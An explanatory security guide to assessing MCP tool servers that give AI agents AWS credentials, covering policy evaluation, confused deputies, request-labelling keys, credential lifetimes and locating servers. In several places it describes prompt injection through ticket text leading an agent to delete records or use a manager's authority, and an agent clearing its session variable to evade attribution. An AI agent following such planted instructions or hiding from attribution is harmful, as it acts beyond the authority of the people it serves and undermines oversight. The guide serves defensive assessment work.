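# Assessing the risk of tool servers that give AI agents access to cloud accounts and data

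## How a tool server connects an AI agent to a cloud account

A tool server is a program that offers tools to an AI agent and carries out the agent's calls to them. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools, for example to search a document store, query a database or restart a machine. The model only produces text, which the server turns into an action. When the action takes place in a cloud account, the server also needs a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves which identity it acts as. A server built to look up support tickets may hold a credential that gives access to much more than tickets, so its risk depends on the credential as well as the tools.

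The common standard for these exchanges is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open set of message formats that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted the protocol since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders*, by the protocol's lead maintainers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026), reports more than 700 million downloads of the MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, compared with about 90 million in November 2025. Automated builds download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a better guide to growth than to the number of servers.

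### One request from start to finish

At a hypothetical company, support staff use an agent to handle customers' tickets. An employee asks the agent what the customer in ticket 4127 wants.

The application the employee types into is the MCP "host". According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host creates a separate client for each tool server it connects to. A local server runs on the same machine as the host, exchanges messages with it through standard input and output (stdio), and typically serves one client. A remote server, like the invented company's, receives messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web, and typically serves many clients.

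Before the model can choose a tool, it needs to know what there is. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it takes. The host gives this list to the model along with the employee's question. The model settles on `read_ticket` and produces the tool's name and the ticket number. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers this exchange, describes tools as "model-controlled": the model can find and call them without the user naming one. The client then sends the call, which looks like this with the housekeeping fields left out:

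```
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "read_ticket",
              "arguments": { "ticket_id": "4127" } } }
```

The server's code turns this message, which contains nothing about the cloud, into a request to read one item in the ticket store. It then signs the request with the server's cloud credential.

A customer uses a cloud account to rent storage, databases, machines and other services from a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Every request to those services comes from an identity. Some identities belong permanently to a person or program. A role is an identity with a set of permissions that a person or program can take on using temporary credentials from the provider. Policies are short documents that determine what each identity may do by listing actions and the resources they apply to. One of AWS's sample policies allows an identity to read stored files but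 prohibits it from deleting them under certain conditions. Google's and Microsoft's clouds have equivalent features under other names.

The company's server runs on a cloud machine to which the company has assigned a role, so the server needs no stored key. Instead, it fetches temporary credentials for the role from the machine's metadata service, an internal address that programs on the machine can reach. The server signs its request with these credentials and sends it to the provider, which looks up the policies that apply to the role. Several layers of policy can apply at once, and together they determine the role's effective permissions. These permissions include reading the ticket store, so the provider returns the ticket. The provider bases this decision on the identity, the action, the resource and some circumstances of the request, not on the employee's question or the model's reasons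 for the call.

The server puts the ticket in a result message, the client passes it to the host, and the host adds it to the model's input. The model then answers the employee or calls another tool. Its input now contains both the customer's words and the employee's question. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions that someone has planted in material it reads.

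This request passed two checkpoints, one where the tool server may check who is calling it and another where the cloud checks the tool server. MCP's authorization rules cover only the first, and they forbid a server to reuse the caller's token at the second. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that a server that forwarded such tokens could let callers bypass limits on the service behind it, and would make it less clear from the records who did what. In a simple deployment, every employee's request therefore reaches the cloud under the same role. A company that runs its own server can map each caller to a different role, as AWS points out, but this takes extra programming.

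### Deployment choices that change the risk

In April 2026, AWS published a description of how agents reach its services through MCP. It groups deployments by where the agent runs, who runs the tool server, and whether the customer controls the agent's code. AWS sells some of the options it compares, but customers can check the differences it describes, which mostly follow from who holds the code and the credentials.

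The source of the credential depends largely on where the agent runs. On a developer's own machine, the developer names a credential in a configuration file, and AWS warns that developers often choose their administrator role or even a production role. Those roles have broad permissions because the people using them were expected to exercise judgement. An agent can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement. In a hosting environment, such as AWS's own AgentCore, the organisation rather than each developer sets the role when it creates the environment, though the role can still be too broad. AWS also mentions platforms run by third parties, where the customer does not control the infrastructure, but its advice does not cover them.

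A tool server may be managed, meaning the cloud provider runs it, or self-managed, meaning the customer installs and runs it. AWS patches its managed servers and secures the machines they run on. A customer with a self-managed server takes on that work and also checks the outside software the server depends on. In both cases the customer writes the policies and chooses the credentials, so a managed server that uses an administrator's role can do anything that the role permits and its tools support.

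Another advantage of managed servers is that AWS labels every request that passes through them, and callers cannot forge the label. A policy can use the label to block deletions made through the tool server while still letting the same person delete files by hand. A self-managed server can add similar labels, but its own code has to add them, so they are only as trustworthy as that code.

Control of the agent's code determines when the customer can narrow a permission. A team that writes its own agent can have it request temporary credentials for each tool call, limited to what that tool needs, such as read-only access for a lookup. A team that uses a ready-made coding assistant can only choose a role beforehand and set outer limits on it. If the team also runs a tool server whose code it can change, it can narrow permissions there instead.

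This applies only to requests that go through the tool server. Coding assistants usually also have a shell, a tool for running arbitrary commands, and a command run there can go straight to the cloud with the developer's credentials. That request lacks the label, so a rule that depends on the label has no effect. AWS acknowledges this gap. Only limits on the role itself apply to both paths, which is one reason to start an assessment with the role rather than the tool list.

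### What the protocol leaves optional

MCP began without any rules on authorization. The March 2025 version introduced a framework based on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing limited access tokens, and each later version tightened it (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Servers from the protocol's first year may still rely on the older assumptions.

The US National Security Agency reviewed the protocol's security in May 2026 in an information sheet for organisations adopting it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that a server's security depends on the discipline of the people who build and run it, because the protocol itself guarantees little. It reports that many implementations omit authentication altogether, but gives no count. The sheet cites the November 2025 version of the protocol. The maintainers released a new version on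 28 July 2026, and the table compares the two.

| Matter | NSA sheet, May 2026 | Version of 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who calls the server | Optional | Still optional |
| Tying a session to an identity | Implementers decide | The protocol no longer has sessions; where a server uses OAuth authorization, every HTTP request must carry a token |
| Role-based permissions | No means of exchanging them when a connection starts | No such exchange; a server may show callers only the tools their tokens cover |
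| Token lifetimes | Some drafts recommend expiry and rotation; the core specification does not require them | No new requirement |
| Approval of changed tools | A trusted server can often change what it does without fresh approval | Servers should notify clients that subscribe to changes; no new approval rule |
| Audit logs | Implementers decide | Implementers still decide; the protocol's own logging feature is on its way out |
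| Signed messages | None; protection rests on encrypting the connection | None |

The July column is based mainly on the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the official list of differences from the previous version, which includes no change that makes authorization compulsory. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization as "OPTIONAL". It advises local servers that use stdio to skip the OAuth procedure and take their credentials from the environment, which in practice means using whatever credentials are available on the user's machine.

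Once an operator turns authorization on, the server must verify each token, confirm that it was issued for that server, and refuse any token that fails either check. The July version also requires clients to check, when the information is present, that a login response comes from the authorization service they expected. These rules make it harder for an outsider to call the server with a stolen or misdirected token, but they do not limit the cloud role that the server uses afterwards.

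One complaint in the NSA's sheet is that MCP reverses the usual pattern by having servers make requests of their clients. That complaint is now somewhat weaker because, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a server that needs a confirmation or a missing detail now requests it in the result it returns, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached.

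With sessions removed, a server that has to remember something between calls now gives the model a short string, called a "handle", which the model passes back later. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that anyone who can read or insert such a string can misuse it. That is true of a server that accepts the handle as proof of identity. The specification's design guidance advises, but does not require, servers with authentication to check the caller's rights on every call, whether or not it includes a handle.

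The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not guarantee human approval either. An overview page from the MCP project states that hosts must get the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but also that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The specification's page on tools recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. An assessor therefore cannot infer from a server's use of MCP that anyone checks the caller, approves the call or keeps a record of it, and has to check each of these for the server being assessed.

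The July version was still current in early December 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) lists agent identity and security for large organisations among its priorities, so some rows of the table may change when the next version is released.

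### Risk and the two ways a server does harm

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its consequence. A tool server whose role can erase a production database poses little risk if hardly anyone can influence it and its tools offer no way to erase anything. A server that constantly reads messages from strangers also poses little risk if its role gives access to nothing of value. Likelihood and consequence must both be estimated separately for two cases, because the same role exposes different things in each.

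A misdirected agent does harm through its own error or by following planted instructions, while the tool server works as built. In one AWS example, an agent meant to delete temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. In another, text from an outsider leads an agent meant for database queries to change or delete records. In such cases the agent acts through the server's tools, so if no tool can delete a file, the agent cannot use the server to delete one, even if the role permits it.

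In a server takeover, an attacker controls the tool server and can use its credentials. The attacker might get in through a flaw in the server's code or through a tampered software package that the server loads. AWS describes one such package that reads sensitive files and copies them to a location the attacker controls. The attacker can do anything the role's permissions allow, including actions that none of the server's listed tools perform.

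AWS generally advises assuming that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. That is accurate for a takeover but overstates the danger from a misdirected agent with a few narrow tools. AWS's own example of file deletion applies only if some tool can make the call. Misdirection can lead to a takeover, however. The NSA sheet describes MCP agents that passed unchecked tool arguments to a component that executed them, which let attackers run commands of their choice. With a flaw like that, a planted instruction could be the first step of a takeover. An agent with a shell and a developer's credentials is also close to the takeover case from the start, since it can use those credentials without going through any tool server.

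### The example in full

The invented company's support agent has three tools. `read_ticket` returns a ticket's text. `post_reply` sends text to customers. `run_report` starts a function called `nightly-report`, a small program that the cloud runs on demand.

The company installed the tool server and runs it itself, on a cloud machine under the role `support-tools`. The function `nightly-report` runs under a different role, `report-runner`. Between them the two roles have these permissions:

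| Role | Resource | What the role may do |
|---|---|---|
| `support-tools` | Ticket store | Read and write |
| `support-tools` | A stored secret: the password to a copy of the customer database | Read |
| `support-tools` | The function `nightly-report` | Run it and change it |
| `report-runner` | Production database | Write |

The copy of the customer database is on the same private network as the machine that runs the tool server.

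## What a tool server's credentials allow

No single document lists what the role `support-tools` may do, so an assessor has to combine the several policies that determine its access to the ticket store. Different people may have written these policies at different times. Cloud providers differ in how they combine policies. The rules below are those of AWS, which the invented company uses.

### Combining the policies

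AWS refuses every request that no policy allows, except those from the root user. This identity comes with a new account and has full access.

Permissions come from two kinds of policy. An identity-based policy belongs to a role or user and lists what that role or user may do. A resource-based policy belongs to a resource, such as a storage bucket, and lists who may use it. Within one account, a grant from either policy is normally enough, so AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes the resulting permissions as the union of the two.

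Other policies only set a maximum. They grant nothing, and a request outside the maximum fails however generous the grants are.

- A permission boundary limits one role or user. Security teams attach boundaries so that a badly written grant cannot give away too much.
- A session policy limits one set of temporary credentials. A program supplies it when requesting the credentials.
- A service control policy limits the identities in the accounts it covers.
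- A resource control policy limits access to the resources in the accounts it covers, including access by identities from elsewhere.

Any of these policies can also contain an explicit denial, which overrides every grant. AWS's enforcement code looks for denials before anything else, as AWS (2025) explains, but an assessor can subtract them at the end and get the same answer:

```
E = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S ∩ O) \ D
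```

E is the set of effective permissions. I is the set of grants from identity-based policies, R is the set of grants from resource-based policies, B is the permission boundary, S is the session policy, O is what the organisation-wide policies allow (service control and resource control policies together), and D is everything that any policy explicitly denies. Each set contains pairs of an action and a resource, such as the action "read" and the resource "ticket store". A maximum that isn't set drops out of the formula, so deleting a boundary can widen a role's permissions without any change to its grants.

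Suppose the policy on `support-tools` allows it to read, write, delete and export tickets, because the policy's author expected to need all four. The security team's boundary covers only reading, writing and deleting. There is no session policy. The organisation-wide policies generally allow all four actions, but one explicitly denies deletion in production accounts, and the ticket store is in a production account.

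```
I = {read, write, delete, export}
B = {read, write, delete}
D = {delete}
E = (I ∩ B) \ D = {read, write}
```

Anyone who read only the role's own policy would count two permissions too many.

The company could narrow the result further for each tool. Before carrying out `read_ticket`, the server's code could request credentials with a session policy that covers only reading, so that E is {read} for that call. This helps against a misdirected agent but does little against a server takeover, because the attacker can request credentials without the session policy and get {read, write} again. The boundary, the organisation-wide policies and the explicit denials would still apply after a takeover, because they do not depend on the server's code.

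Policies can also contain conditions, for example on the network a request comes from. E can therefore differ between two requests by the same role, so a cautious assessor calculates E for the most permissive circumstances that an agent or attacker could bring about.

### Where resource policies complicate the formula

When a program assumes a role, AWS creates a session with its own identifier, and the session makes the requests. A resource-based policy can name either the role or the session. If it names the role, the permissions boundary and the session policy still limit the grant. They limit it only where they explicitly deny access if the policy names the session, or if it opens the grant to everyone and uses a condition to pick out the role.

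With X for grants of this direct kind, the formula becomes:

```
E = ((((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ S) ∪ X) ∩ O) \ D
```

A colleague might add a line to the ticket store's own policy that lets `support-tools` export tickets. The role still couldn't export them, because its boundary doesn't allow exporting. But if the line named the role's current session instead of the role itself, exporting would work despite the boundary. The role couldn't delete tickets in either case, because a policy explicitly denies deletion. A security team that wants to be sure an action is blocked should therefore deny it explicitly.

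There are also exceptions where a grant in the caller's own policy is not enough. The policy on an encryption key in AWS's key service must itself allow the access, and so must the trust policy that determines who may take on a role. Requests from one account to another follow separate rules, and both accounts generally have to allow the access.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, comments that the step for resource-based policies in AWS's flowchart of this process is much more complex than it looks. An assessor therefore needs to read the policies on the most valuable resources as well as those on the server's role.

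### Whose identity the server uses

The formula gives the permissions of one identity, so the assessor has to know which identity the server uses. The invented company's server uses its own identity, `support-tools`, for every employee, so one calculation covers all employees, and the company can limit the role to the permissions the server needs.

AWS's managed server instead uses the credentials of whoever connects to it. The same instruction can therefore produce different results for two people with different permissions. The assessor needs E for each person who can connect, and the person with the broadest permissions sets the worst case. That person may be the root user, whom AWS allows to connect without any further permission. Identity-based policies don't restrict the root user, but a service control policy can do so in an ordinary member account.

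When a tool server runs on a developer's machine, the developer chooses which identity it uses. AWS recommends creating narrower roles for agents, but each developer decides whether to do so. A permission boundary applies either way. However, if the developer has configured the server to use their everyday role, the boundary also restricts their own work, which makes it hard to set one strict enough for an agent.

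### How long a stolen credential works

The way a server holds its credential has no effect on E. It mainly determines how long a stolen copy stays useful.

| Form of credential | Life of a stolen copy | What ends it early |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term access key in a file or environment variable | No built-in limit | Someone disables the key |
| Temporary credentials for a role | Often one hour | Someone adds a denial to the role |
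| Browser sign-in to AWS's managed server | Access token: one hour. Refresh token, which obtains new access tokens: up to 12 hours | A change of policy or password stops renewal, but the current access token keeps working |

Long-term keys are increasingly avoidable. AWS says a newer command, `aws login`, gives developers local credentials without one. A policy can also require temporary credentials by checking the date they were issued. Requests signed with a long-term key have no such date, so they fail the check.

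Expiry matters most when an attacker copies a credential but doesn't keep access to the machine it came from. An attacker who still controls the company's cloud machine can keep fetching new credentials from its metadata service. AWS suggests "data perimeters" as an additional defence. These policies accept requests only from expected networks and only for trusted resources, so a credential copied to another network may not work there.

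AWS added browser sign-in for its managed server on 9 July 2026. The user signs in and approves the application on a consent page, and the application then receives tokens. According to AWS, each access token is tied to one client, one server and one user session, and the client cannot read the cloud credentials encrypted inside it. Each refresh token works once, and a second use invalidates all the session's tokens. These limits make a stolen token less useful than a stolen key.

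Signing in through the consent page gives the agent the user's full permissions and no more, though the page may suggest that the access is limited. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "OAuth Authentication" Feature of the AWS MCP Server* (2026) reports a test by an outside user, in which operations ran with the permissions of that user's role. An agent can keep working for up to an hour after an administrator revokes its session, so to stop it immediately AWS advises a policy that denies all requests from that sign-in session.

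In December 2026, AWS previewed a fourth arrangement, in which each agent has its own identity. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that AWS compares a running program's environment with a template and then issues short-lived credentials to that program alone. An attacker who breaks into one program would no longer expose every program that used to share its role. AWS says it wants an agent to have "no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* replies that an agent under a broad role can still do everything the role allows, whatever its identity is called. Separate identities would make it easier to give each agent narrow permissions, but somebody would still have to write the policies that define them.

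### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. This can happen even when the program works exactly as intended, because the system it calls checks the program's rights and has no information about the person who made the request.

In an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, AWS's CloudTrail service records activity in an account and writes the records to a storage bucket. It uses the same service name for every customer, so if a bucket's policy trusts that name without further conditions, a stranger can set up CloudTrail in another account and have it write to the bucket. Adding a condition on `aws:SourceArn`, which identifies the resource the service is acting for, prevents this.

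That remedy does not work for the invented company's tool server, because AWS supplies `aws:SourceArn` only when one of its own services makes the request directly, and the company's server signs its requests as `support-tools`. Suppose trainees may not read tickets about legal disputes. A trainee who asks the agent for such a ticket will still get it, because AWS checks the permissions of the server's role, which may read every ticket. The company can prevent this by having the server's code check the trainee's rights, or by having the server act under an identity with those same rights.

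Using the caller's identity solves the trainee's case, but it doesn't stop a customer from using a manager's permissions. If a customer writes instructions into a ticket and a manager's agent follows them, the request carries the manager's authority and passes every permission check. No identity check at the cloud can detect this, because the call did come from the manager's agent.

However, replacing `support-tools` with the caller's identity could increase the damage from a planted instruction, because a manager or developer often has far more access than a support server needs. A company that controls the server's code can avoid this by combining the two approaches. The server takes on a role that matches the caller and adds a session policy for the tool in use. The call then succeeds only if both the role and the session policy allow it.

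### Should an assessor count permissions that no tool uses?

Under the three principles of AWS's April 2026 guidance, organisations should assume that an agent could use any permission it has, should control which roles agents use, and should apply different rules to agents and people.

The reason for the assumption about permissions is that agents are harder to review than ordinary programs. A reviewer can read an ordinary program and list the cloud operations it will request. An agent's code shows which tools are available, but the model chooses among them and fills in the arguments as it works. AWS therefore advises designers to ask how much harm the agent could do if it went outside its intended use, and to set permissions according to how much harm they can accept.

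This sometimes overestimates risk. `support-tools` has permission to read the password to a copy of the customer database and to change the function `nightly-report`. None of the agent's three tools does either, so a misdirected agent cannot use these permissions.

A server takeover exposes both the password and the function, and these may in turn open further systems, which the formula for a single role does not show. If T is the set of operations that the tools can carry out, the two cases come to:

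```
Misdirected agent:  E ∩ T
Server takeover:    E, worked out without any session policy
                    that the server's own code adds
```

An assessor can rely on the smaller set, E ∩ T, only after establishing what T contains, which is hard. T depends on what the tools' code does with every possible argument, and this can be much more than what their descriptions cover. For example, a tool that accepts any database query has a large T, even if everyone uses it only to look up order numbers.

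T also changes. AWS notes that developers tend to add permissions as agents gain tools and rarely remove unused ones. A permission that no tool uses today becomes available to a misdirected agent as soon as someone adds a tool that uses it, and that person may not know the permission exists. Unused permissions are therefore worth removing even where the present risk is low. But estimating the present risk by counting everything the role allows would make a server with three narrow tools look as dangerous as one that can run any command.

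A narrow role, a permission boundary and organisation-wide policies reduce E itself, so they help in both cases. A team can use them even if it cannot change its agent's code.

### When one tool can do almost everything

AWS's managed server, generally available since 6 May 2026, is the clearest case in which E ∩ T is almost the same as E. Its `call_aws` tool can carry out any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the user's credentials, and AWS promises to support new operations within days of their release, so T covers practically everything AWS offers. Even if the server has no flaws, a planted instruction can lead the agent to do nearly anything the user is allowed to do in the account.

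The number of tools on a server is a poor guide to how much it can do. AWS describes its server's set of tools as small and fixed, and on a list it would look more limited than a server with forty narrow tools. One tool, `run_script`, runs short Python programs that can chain many operations together. The programs run in a closed environment on AWS's side, with no access to the network or the user's own files, which protects the user's machine. However, they have the user's full cloud permissions, so this isolation does not protect the account.

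AWS's launch announcement presents the server as a way to give an agent access without "handing it the keys to the kingdom". That description is fair for a user with a narrow role. But if an administrator connects with their usual role, the agent gets all of that role's permissions unless a policy restricts requests made through the server.

Some differences from a takeover remain. An agent that works through the managed server does not hold the user's credentials and cannot use them elsewhere. The application running the agent may ask the user before each call. AWS also marks the requests, which is the most useful difference for a policy author.

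### Marking requests that come through a managed server

Every request to AWS comes with facts about it, called context keys, which policies can test. AWS's managed tool servers label their requests with two such keys. `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when a request came through any of these servers. `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the name of the server, such as `eks-mcp.amazonaws.com`. An administrator can therefore set one rule for all managed servers or different rules for each.

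The keys are useful because the person and the agent share an identity. At the invented company, though, only the tool server uses the `support-tools` role, so the company can put any denial it wants for the agent directly on that role, without a condition.

Self-managed servers do not set the keys, though their code can tag the session when it assumes a role. An attacker who takes over the server can leave the tag off, and a rule that denies access based on the tag then has no effect. A safer rule grants access only to sessions with a narrow set of permissions, rather than relying on the tag to remove permissions.

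An agent with a shell can also reach the cloud through the shell, and those requests carry neither key. AWS suggests removing general-purpose tools such as the shell from agents that only need the tool server. This is rarely practical for coding assistants, since much of their work is running commands.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a partial way around this. Coding assistants set environment variables for the commands they run, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`. A program that fetches the developer's credentials can look for these variables and pass what it finds to the company's sign-in system. The sign-in system then adds to the login token whether a person or an agent is asking for the credentials and, if it is an agent, which session. AWS can then include this information in its activity records, even for requests from a shell.

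The method relies on agents identifying themselves, which Steele argues they generally do. This is reasonable for working out afterwards which agent deleted a file, but it is a weak barrier because a command that clears the variable before requesting credentials would look like it came from a person. An agent could run such a command by accident or by following a planted instruction.

### Two versions of one policy

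A pair of sample policies from AWS shows how easily a rule about these keys can go wrong. Both concern Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), which customers use to run applications on clusters of machines. Both allow EKS operations that come through the EKS tool server, and both add a denial to keep other managed servers out. The denials differ. In shortened form, AWS published this one in March 2026:

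```
Deny all EKS operations if
    aws:CalledViaAWSMCP is not "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
```

The April version has an extra condition:

```
Deny all EKS operations if
    aws:ViaAWSMCPService is true
    and aws:CalledViaAWSMCP is not "eks-mcp.amazonaws.com"
```

The March denial also applies to people who call EKS directly, although its label in the policy, "DenyEKSOperationsViaOtherMCP", suggests that it concerns only tool servers. The documentation of the keys confirms that `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` is absent from direct calls, and AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements*, the reference for policy conditions, states that a condition requiring a key *not* to match is true when the key is absent. Because an explicit denial overrides every grant, no other policy can allow these calls.

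The extra condition in April prevents this. It requires a key to be true, and it fails when the key is absent. The denial applies only when both conditions hold, so it does not apply to direct calls, which lack the key.

| Route of the EKS request | March denial | April denial |
|---|---|---|
| EKS tool server | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| AWS's general tool server | Blocks | Blocks |
| Person calling AWS directly | Blocks | Does not apply |
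| Agent using a shell | Blocks | Does not apply |
| Self-managed tool server | Blocks | Does not apply |

A company that copied the March version to restrain its agents may also have blocked its engineers, and any automated deployments that run under the same identities, from using EKS. The March version does stop agents from calling EKS directly from a shell. The April version allows direct calls again, but only if another policy grants them, because the sample's own grant covers only requests through the EKS server. A company that wants engineers to have direct access and agents to have none has to give them separate roles, since neither version distinguishes an engineer's command from one that an agent runs in the engineer's shell.

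AWS's documentation is slightly inconsistent about the other key, `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which it describes as false for direct calls but also as present only when a managed server makes the request. The April denial works under either description because it tests for true. A rule that tests for false, perhaps to grant something only to people, would fail if the key is absent from direct calls.

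### Older denials that no longer work

Before these keys became the standard method, administrators could control AWS's general tool server through permissions for using the server itself. For example, they could limit agents to reading by denying `aws-mcp:CallReadWriteTool` but not `aws-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool`. AWS has since dropped these permissions, and access now depends on the user's permission for the underlying operation. According to AWS, policies that mention the old permissions no longer have any effect, even if they deny access.

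A denial of this kind still looks valid in the account. An assessor who assumes it works would include the operations it mentions in D and make E too small. Its replacement denies all operations, or the dangerous ones, when `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true.

For the EKS tool server, AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon EKS MCP Server* still listed three similar permissions as of September 2026: one for using the server, one for its read-only tools and one for its privileged tools. It did not specify whether AWS still enforces them. An administrator who depends on one of these permissions should test it with a harmless call that it ought to block.

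## Finding the tool servers and the credentials they use

An assessor can work out a tool server's effective permissions only after finding the server and identifying its role. A developer can connect a coding assistant to AWS's managed server with one install command, so a company may have servers that its security team doesn't know about. The table compares seven places to look.

| Source | What it shows | What it misses | Access needed |
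|---|---|---|---|
| Agent configuration files | Servers that a developer has connected, often with a credential setting | The cloud role behind a server that runs elsewhere | Developers' machines |
| Cloud workloads and containers | Programs running in the cloud and the roles attached to them | Servers on laptops; roles that a program takes on while running | Settings of every cloud account, and the container images |
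| Role tags | Roles that someone has marked for agents | Unmarked roles, including developers' everyday ones | Permission to list roles in every account |
| Cloud audit logs | Operations that took place, and the role behind each | Idle servers; databases that a server opens with a password | The logs, with the right logging already on |
| Network scans | Servers that listen on a network | Local servers that use stdio; cloud roles | A position on the network and permission to scan |
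| Source code | Tools, and how the code obtains credentials | Whether anyone runs the code, and in which version | Code repositories |
| Public registries | Published servers, versions and addresses | Private servers; who uses the public ones | None |

### Configuration files and cloud workloads

Coding assistants list their tool servers in a configuration file, often called `mcp.json`. AWS's *Getting started* gives the path for Kiro, AWS's own assistant, as `~/.kiro/settings/mcp.json`. An entry contains the command that starts either a local server or a proxy to a remote one, and it may name an AWS profile. A profile is a named group of credential settings on the developer's machine, so the assessor checks the profile for the role and account. AWS's sample entry for Kiro names no profile, so the proxy uses the credentials the machine supplies by default.

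A search for `mcp.json` can miss servers, because the plugins for Claude Code and Codex, two coding assistants, include their own connection settings. Listing the servers from inside the assistant is a useful check, and AWS gives the command for this in Kiro's command-line version as `/mcp`. The search can also overcount the servers that give access to an account, because the same plugins connect even on a machine without credentials. The agent can then search AWS's documentation but can't access an account. Some developers put access keys directly in `mcp.json`, so whoever collects the files should note where a key is without copying it.

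One entry can stand for several roles. Until June 2026, a developer had to restart the server to change accounts, but an agent can now switch between accounts and roles within one session (AWS, 2026). According to AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools*, the proxy adds an optional `aws_profile` argument to the tools that use credentials, the agent fills it in, and the proxy removes it before passing the call on. The assessor should therefore record every profile in the proxy's settings, including those the agent has not used yet.

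For a remote server, the developer's machine may hold only its address. At the invented company, no file on an employee's laptop mentions the `support-tools` role. The assessor finds it by listing the company's cloud machines and the roles attached to them, then works out which machines run tool servers, for example by looking for MCP software kits among the installed packages. A hosted agent can also use its attached role to take on other roles for particular tools. The assessor can find those by checking which roles the attached role is allowed to assume.

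AWS recommends tagging every role meant for agents, for example with `Usage` = `Agent`. A security team can then list the tagged roles across all accounts and pick out any without a permission boundary. The team most needs to find developers who connect an assistant under an administrator role, but the list omits those roles because they are untagged.

### Recognising agents in the audit log

When an agent uses AWS's managed server, CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, can produce one record of the tool call and another of the cloud operation that followed. AWS's sample record of a cloud operation shows that an agent read a stored file under a developer's role. The sample record of a tool call comes from AWS's logging page for the server.

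| Field | Record of the tool call | Record of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| `eventName` | `CallTool` | `GetObject` |
| `eventType` | `AwsMcpEvent` | `AwsApiCall` |
| `eventSource` | The tool server's address | `s3.amazonaws.com`, the storage service |
| `invokedBy` | Not in the sample | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |
| `sourceIPAddress` | Where the call came from | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` |
| `eventCategory` | `Data` | `Data` |

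The server's name in `sourceIPAddress`, `invokedBy` and `userAgent` shows that the request came through the managed server. If the developer had read the file directly, `sourceIPAddress` would normally contain a network address. The identity part of the record still contains the developer's role, so an assessor can search for the server's name and collect the roles that appear beside it.

This search works only if the company has turned on data event logging. By default, a CloudTrail trail records management events, such as creating a role, but not data events, such as reading a file. AWS classifies operations that arrive through its managed tool servers as data events, so an assessor who searches a log without them may find no agent activity and wrongly conclude that nobody uses the server. Turning on the logging later doesn't recover earlier calls. The categories also vary between servers.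 In AWS's examples for its SageMaker Unified Studio server, the tool call is a management event.

The record of a tool call includes an exact copy of the arguments and a field for the tool's response. The log may therefore contain customers' data, and the company should limit who can read it. The log also omits the prefix that assistants put before tool names, so `aws___retrieve_skill` in the assistant is `retrieve_skill` in the log. The assessor needs to remove the prefix before comparing the assistant's tool names with those in the log.

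When a user approves an application through browser sign-in, CloudTrail also records an `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` event with the application's identifier and the server it will use. The assessor can therefore investigate the connection even if the agent has not yet done anything. Later calls include the identifier of the sign-in session, which links them to that approval.

For a self-managed server, the assessor can look instead for session tags, if the server's code adds them when it assumes a role. AWS's example sets `AccessType` to `AI` and `MCPServer` to the server's name. The tags appear in the record of the `AssumeRole` request, under `requestParameters.principalTags`. The assessor can then search later records for the session name in that request to find what the agent did next. The server should use a different name for each session, because a fixed name, such as `mcp-server-session`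 in AWS's sample code, makes sessions hard to tell apart.

The invented company can recognise its server without tags, since nothing else uses `support-tools`, but the log does not show which employee asked for a ticket. It could show this if the server's code were changed to take on a role for each request and put an employee identifier in the session name.

Commands that an agent runs in a shell look like the developer's own, though Steele describes a partial remedy. If the support server used the stored password to log in to the copy of the customer database, CloudTrail might record that the password was read but not the queries that followed. The assessor would need the database's own logs to see those.

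### Network scans and source code

A network scan sends a message such as `tools/list` to one address after another. A server that doesn't check its callers returns its list of tools. A server that requires a token refuses, though the refusal may still reveal that something is there. The company's support server is on a private network, so the assessor would have to scan from inside that network to find it. Records of outgoing connections can help find servers run by others. A laptop that regularly contacts `aws-mcp.us-east-1.api.aws` is probably using AWS's managed server, even if its configuration files don't mention it.

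Source code can provide the fullest description of the tools, because it includes the handler that carries out each call. Automated scanning is less reliable for judging how dangerous they are. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran a pattern-based scanner over the code of 14,353 publicly listed servers and recovered 69,027 tool definitions. Kraishan then checked by hand 42 of the scanner's warnings in each of seven categories:

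| Warning | Correct out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 39 |
| Caller's token passed on to another service | 33 |
| Network access without authentication | 30 |
| Outgoing request to an unchecked address | 30 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 16 |
| Overly broad permissions | 10 |
| Command injection | 7 |

The scanner was least accurate when a warning depended on what happens to a value later, such as whether text ever reaches a command line. Overly broad permissions matter most when assessing cloud access, but about three in four of the scanner's warnings about them were wrong. An assessor learns more about these permissions from the role's policies than from a scan of the server's code.

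### The inventory record

The results of these searches belong in one record for each combination of server and role. A developer's proxy with three profiles that lead to three roles needs three records. For the support server, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the assessor finds it |
|---|---|---|
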